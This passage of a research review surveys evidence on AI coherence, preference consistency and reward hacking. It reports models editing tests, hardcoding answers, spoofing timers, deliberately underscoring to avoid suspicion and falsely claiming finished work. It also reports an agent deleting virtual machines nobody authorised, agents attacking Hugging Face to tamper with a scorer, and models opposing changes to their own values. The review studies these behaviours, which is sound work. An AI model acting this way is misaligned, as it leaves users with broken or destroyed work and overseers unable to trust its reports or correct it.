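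Part of any rise in error incoherence may come from how it is measured. A model that improves from the second row of the table to the third has less bias and less variance, but its error incoherence increases from 60 to 90 percent. The fall on easy questions could also be misleading. The calculation assumes that the answer key is correct, so a model counts as biased if it always gives the right answer to a question whose key is wrong. As the model stops making other errors, such questions account for more of its total measured error.

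### What the critics dispute

RobertM mainly objected that error incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. One of the authors agreed that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

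Another commenter objected that an effective agent may have good reason to vary its behavior. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move a third of the time, and an observer who expected one particular move would count much of this as variance. The problem is smaller when researchers record results, as they did for SWE-bench, because an agent can vary its methods while pursuing the same goal.

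The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that coherence should be hard to achieve, because a language model has to learn to behave like an optimizer and only a tiny fraction of possible systems do. RobertM responded with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which said that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare and that training finds them anyway. One of the paper's authors agreed, and said that any useful property is hard to train, including the right goal. The rarity of optimizers therefore gives no reason to expect a system to learn the right goal before it learns to pursue goals effectively.

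David Johnston, a commenter who partly defended the paper, explained how its results could bear on the risk from a model with the wrong goal. Suppose a model acquires a general ability to get things done, but its training only loosely determines what it tries to do. It should then usually know which action serves its goal and take that action every time, so its failures should be consistent. If a very capable model's errors are mostly scattered, that is some evidence against this picture, though Johnston wasn't sure how strong.

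The evidence is weakest for a model that hides its aims. RobertM pointed out that such a model could look friendly but incoherent while researchers are measuring it, because the only errors it would show are unintended ones. An author replied that a deceptive model would fail consistently, which would be measured as bias. But that is true only of tests in which the model acts on its real aims. Like Yudkowsky's con man, it could behave well during testing and act on those aims later.

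Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. They don't claim that such a system would be safe. Error incoherence describes only a model's errors, not how much it achieves when it succeeds, so a model with high error incoherence can still be effective.

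### Preferences that fit together better

Research on preferences has found growing consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome $x$ a score that varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. The probability $p$ that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

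$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 percent of the time.

The scores predicted choices more accurately in larger models. This partly answers Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some score. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers fitted only 1,000 numbers and tested them on choices they hadn't used for the fitting. A model with disorderly preferences would have failed this test.

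Circular preferences, like those of the traveler who pays for taxi rides around San Francisco Bay, were also rarer in larger models. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as an agent that maximizes its expected score would. The researchers could estimate the scores from a model's internal activity, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models.

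Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted models' answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option just over 60 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models therefore behaved more like maximizers, though they still often named another option.

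These findings are compatible with scattered errors. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the accuracy of their scores using only which option a model chose more often, so choosing an option 60 percent of the time counted the same as always choosing it. A model can have an orderly ranking on average and still give different answers from one run to the next. It can also rank outcomes sensibly in one-word answers but lose track of its task after a hundred steps.

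One of their results conflicts with the idea that more capable models come closer to the ideal. The researchers asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and a different sum later. As models became more capable, their choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by $1+n$ for a wait of $n$ months. It prefers \$100 now to \$150 in a month, because the later sum is worth only \$75 to it. But it prefers \$150 in 13 months to \$100 in 12, because the \$150 is worth \$10.71 to it now and the \$100 only \$7.69. If it uses the same rule every month, it will plan to wait for the larger sum but take the smaller one when month 12 arrives. An agent with an exponential curve would never reverse its choice like this.

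Mazeika and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic curve differently, as a sign that models give considerable weight to the distant future. They didn't test whether a model changes its mind. But people also discount the future hyperbolically, so on this point larger models seem to have moved closer to human behavior than to an ideal agent's. The preferences of different models also became more alike as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. One would expect this convergence if the models were approaching the perfect imitator that Cohen and Hutter describe as the limit.

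Some of the preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, but they were also more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power. Greater coherence doesn't determine which outcomes a model prefers, and a consistent ranking of 500 listed outcomes doesn't show that a model would search for an extreme outcome outside that list.

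### How the target affects the result

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with targets they considered correct, whereas unbounded analysis is about agents that pursue faulty targets. To see why this matters, suppose designers want a machine to produce 10 units a day, but the score they train it on is highest at 14. An early version averages 12 units with a variance of 9, and a more capable version averages 14 with a variance of 1.

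| Machine | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, faulty score | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |
| Capable version, faulty score | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Capable version, correct score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The two capable versions are equally reliable, but nearly all the error is consistent in one and none of it is in the other. With the faulty score, greater capability makes the machine worse and more consistent, as defenders of unbounded analysis predict.

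Hägele and colleagues make a similar point by dividing bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate if designers specify the objective badly, because greater capability reduces variance and the first gap but not the second. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, by which they mean exploiting flaws in the training objective.

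The scattered errors are therefore weak evidence against edge instantiation, which requires a faulty score. Soares argued from the example of evolution that a system trained on a correct objective will still acquire a different goal and pursue it competently, and the errors are stronger evidence against that claim.

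## What frontier models do in tests and in use

A coding agent usually has to pass a set of automatic tests, while its users want software that works. Because such targets are faulty, the failures of the most capable models in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence on edge instantiation than errors on questions with a correct answer key. An agent with a limited search would probably take the first shortcut it found that passed the tests, then stop. An agent more like Yudkowsky's broom would keep seeking a higher score or greater certainty of success, even if this harmed things the score doesn't measure.

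### Shortcuts in programming tests

METR, an organization that tests AI models independently of their developers, reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating on its programming tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one of METR's examples, in which a model tricked the scoring program by replacing the function that tells the time. If a program's score depends on its speed, falsifying the time can earn a higher score than any honest solution. This shortcut is then an extreme solution of the kind that edge instantiation predicts, but a model can find it without a long search.

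*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reproduces METR's results for five versions of a prompt, none of which came close to stopping the model from cheating. The model cheated 80 percent of the time with the original prompt and just as often when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate was 70 percent when the prompt said that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95 percent when it asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

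Zhong and colleagues made cheating easier to count by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the automatic tests so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In their simplest example, a model has to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model adds an exception for 7.

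GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which one test was wrong, but only 2.9 percent of the equivalent tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. A few returned an object that the computer would treat as equal to anything.

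That last method defeats any test that checks for equality, so it goes further than an exception for the number 7. But a model gains nothing beyond a pass, so these results can't show whether it would have gone further for extra points. Zhong and colleagues learned more by letting the models stop and report a faulty task to a person. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49 to 12 percent. Reporting the problem ended the attempt without a pass, so an agent that cared only about passing would not have done it. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

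Detailed instructions also helped more here than in METR's test. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flaw it found in the tests. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Much of the cheating by these models seems to depend on what they take the instructions to permit. Allowing several attempts raised the average rate across all models from 33 to 38 percent on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

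### Three estimates for one model

Cheating has since become common enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how many hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

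| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

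On several of the long tasks that matter most for METR's estimate, every attempt it had collected involved cheating, so leaving out those attempts left it with no data for those tasks. This fits Rogero's report that, on another benchmark, models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. A limited optimizer would behave this way if it looked for a shortcut only after ordinary work had failed. But an argmax agent scored on passing might also do honest work on the easy tasks, because an honest pass scores the same as a dishonest one.

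In at least one case, a model chose not to get the highest score it could. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, but it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that simply maximized its test score would have submitted the correct ones. The model's reasoning makes more sense if it was trying to get a score that people would accept, which is a more sophisticated aim but led it away from the highest score.

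### Whether newer models cheat more

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety and capability tests, when they release a major model. These cards show no steady rise or fall in cheating. Anthropic reported that hard-coding, in which a model writes the expected answers into its program, fell by an average of 67 percent in Claude Opus 4 and 69 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, compared with the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues also found that newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, but among all the models they tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more.

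Anthropic's 2026 figures are mixed. The table shows how often three Claude models cheated on tasks with no honest solution. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, and those for Opus 4.7 come from the technology site All Things How.

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
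|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 24% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default but responded much better to an instruction not to cheat. All the coding figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, so they may come from few trials. With 40 trials, the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent would be three cases. On a broader measure, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 overall, though some kinds of misbehavior increased.

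The results for OpenAI's models depend on how people use them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the new model, Sol, wrote a new final response to past conversations. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. In simulated coding work inside the company, Sol more often took actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, although the rate remained low. OpenAI suspects that this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings.

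In one of OpenAI's examples of this persistence, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. Sol was careless, and some work may have been lost, but it chose the nearest substitute for what the user had asked for. OpenAI has a separate severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and had not seen Sol take any such actions.

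Comparisons between developers are also inconsistent. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. On the benchmark SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Cursor also used an automatic auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on which shortcuts a test leaves open.

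METR finds it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

Closing one shortcut often leads an agent to look for another. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the commands agents had been using to find solutions online, the agents tried others. Yudkowsky's broom also responds to restrictions by moving to the next plan on its list. But a limited optimizer would also try something else after its first idea failed. An agent that keeps going after it has found a working shortcut is better evidence that AI systems behave like the broom.

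In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents helped each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they continued for days because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers clearly obtained by cheating.

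The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure they could share. These conclusions come from the agents' written reasoning, which may not always show why an agent acts. The investigators found only rare signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

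The incident resembles the version of the cauldron story in which the broom, already almost sure of success, keeps working to be more certain. The agents, however, thought they were likely to fail, and as far as they could tell, they had not yet found a shortcut that passed. Even a limited optimizer might have continued in their position, so the incident doesn't show that the agents would have gone to such lengths for a tiny gain.

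The incident does show that agents can do serious harm without searching every possible plan. An internal OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent did most of the work, and Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. Hundreds of such agents shared what they learned, so the group could try far more ideas than any one agent could. Wei Dai has raised a similar worry about a search as wide as a society's. A designer who relied on each agent's search being limited would have overlooked the group's wider search.

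Training may also have encouraged the behavior. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before the company noticed, and that training continued after engineers fixed the flaws. If these exploits helped the models earn reward, training would have made the models more likely to look for others.

### Turner's reading of the record

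Alex Turner argues that the amount of cheating by AI systems doesn't refute his 2022 essay on reward. In a later essay, he says the phrase "reward hacking" has covered two behaviors since 2016. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase its reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce an output that earns a high reward, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. He says that almost everything observed so far is specification gaming, while his 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

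Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic gradually led a Claude model towards changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken. This is good evidence that the model had not become a reward optimizer in that setting, but weaker evidence about newer models, which may have had much more reinforcement learning. The experiment also tested only tampering. Turner acknowledges that an agent could choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering, and he knew of no experiment on that.

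A model's written reasoning can't settle the question either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees several possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward as an end in itself. His 2022 essay argued against only the last of these.

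He has made two predictions that others can check. One is that nobody will publish a convincing case of ordinary reinforcement learning producing a reward optimizer. To count, the system would have to prefer reward to task completion more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, without having been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

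The other prediction is that, even if such a case appeared, nobody would show that it was "spontaneous". Researchers could show that a case was spontaneous by reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by removing the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI and finding that the behavior remained, or by giving a credible analysis that traced the behavior to reinforcement learning alone.

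Turner nevertheless considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Their training text also includes claims that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and they may act accordingly if they come to see themselves as such systems. He also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

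The Hugging Face incident comes closer to meeting his criteria than the hardcoded tests do, because many of the agents aimed to trick or tamper with the scorer. But it involved only one evaluation, and the agents didn't face a clear choice between a high score and a completed task. Some had concluded that they couldn't solve their tasks without cheating.

Turner's distinction matters less for edge instantiation than for what goals models have. A model that does not pursue reward can still reach an extreme solution if that solution passes its tests. Even if every recorded case is specification gaming, designers would still have to worry about how extreme a solution a model will use to pass.

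### Why reward-seeking can pay during training

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI argue that training can favor models that try to work out what their grader will reward. A model trained in many environments is scored by many graders, each with its own quirks. It could learn every quirk separately, but working out what the grader will check is a single strategy that works almost everywhere. A model that does this scores as well as an honest one when the grader rewards what the developers intend, and better when the grader makes mistakes, so training never selects against the strategy. Christiano made a similar point about the robot that hides trash under the rug, but a language model can reason about its grader explicitly.

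A model might also seek high reward to protect some other goal, because a low score would lead the training algorithm to change the model's parameters. Researchers call this training-gaming, and Yudkowsky's con man is a similar case. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They don't try to distinguish a training-gaming model from one that values reward for its own sake.

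Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. One copy read that the grader rewards completing tasks and that the leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

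They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Earlier in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

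In a related experiment, the documents described harmless preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training continued, although the trend was stronger in some sets than others. Its behavior changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and developers. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply more responsive to the documents. After another model, gpt-oss-120b, was trained to cheat on tests, the average shift in its behavior toward the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

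These results fill part of the gap Turner pointed out, because the experiment tested a model's reasons for acting and didn't require it to tamper with anything. The late version of o3 usually gave up on the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. That is close to choosing reward over task completion. But the result comes from one kind of task, and the documents may have made honesty seem more important in general, as Højmark and colleagues suspect. The model also didn't try to influence the reward signal, so the experiment doesn't refute Turner's prediction.

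Højmark and colleagues also cite more direct evidence that attending to graders can increase a model's reward. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it earn reward.

None of this shows a model pushing towards an extreme. A model that changes its quotation marks to please a grader makes a very small adjustment, and even the broken promises were the most direct way to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to take control of the reward process, but to do that it would have to look well beyond the options in their experiments.

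### Cheating outside the tests

High rates of cheating in special tests are a poor guide to how often users encounter it, because most known cases come from tests designed to reveal cheating or from training and evaluation runs that researchers examined closely. In one such set of tests, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 aimed their final actions at the grader in about 40 percent of cases. OpenAI found that Sol often reasoned about how it would be graded on impossible coding tasks, but very rarely did so in simulations of ordinary use.

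Models do cheat in real work. Rogero cites a study by the research organization Transluce of records of people using coding agents. It found high rates of "overselling", in which an agent exaggerates its success, and of behavior that weakens monitoring or review. It classed nearly 2 percent as severe. OpenAI found similar behavior in its internal use of models. In one case, Sol was ready to write in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. Falsely claiming success is about the easiest shortcut for an agent to find, because it doesn't even have to fool an automatic test.

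How much cheating people find also depends on how well they can recognize it. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in attempts they knew to be dishonest. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42 to 65 percent in the larger software projects, which are more like professional work. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but it may not show all of the relevant processing. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.
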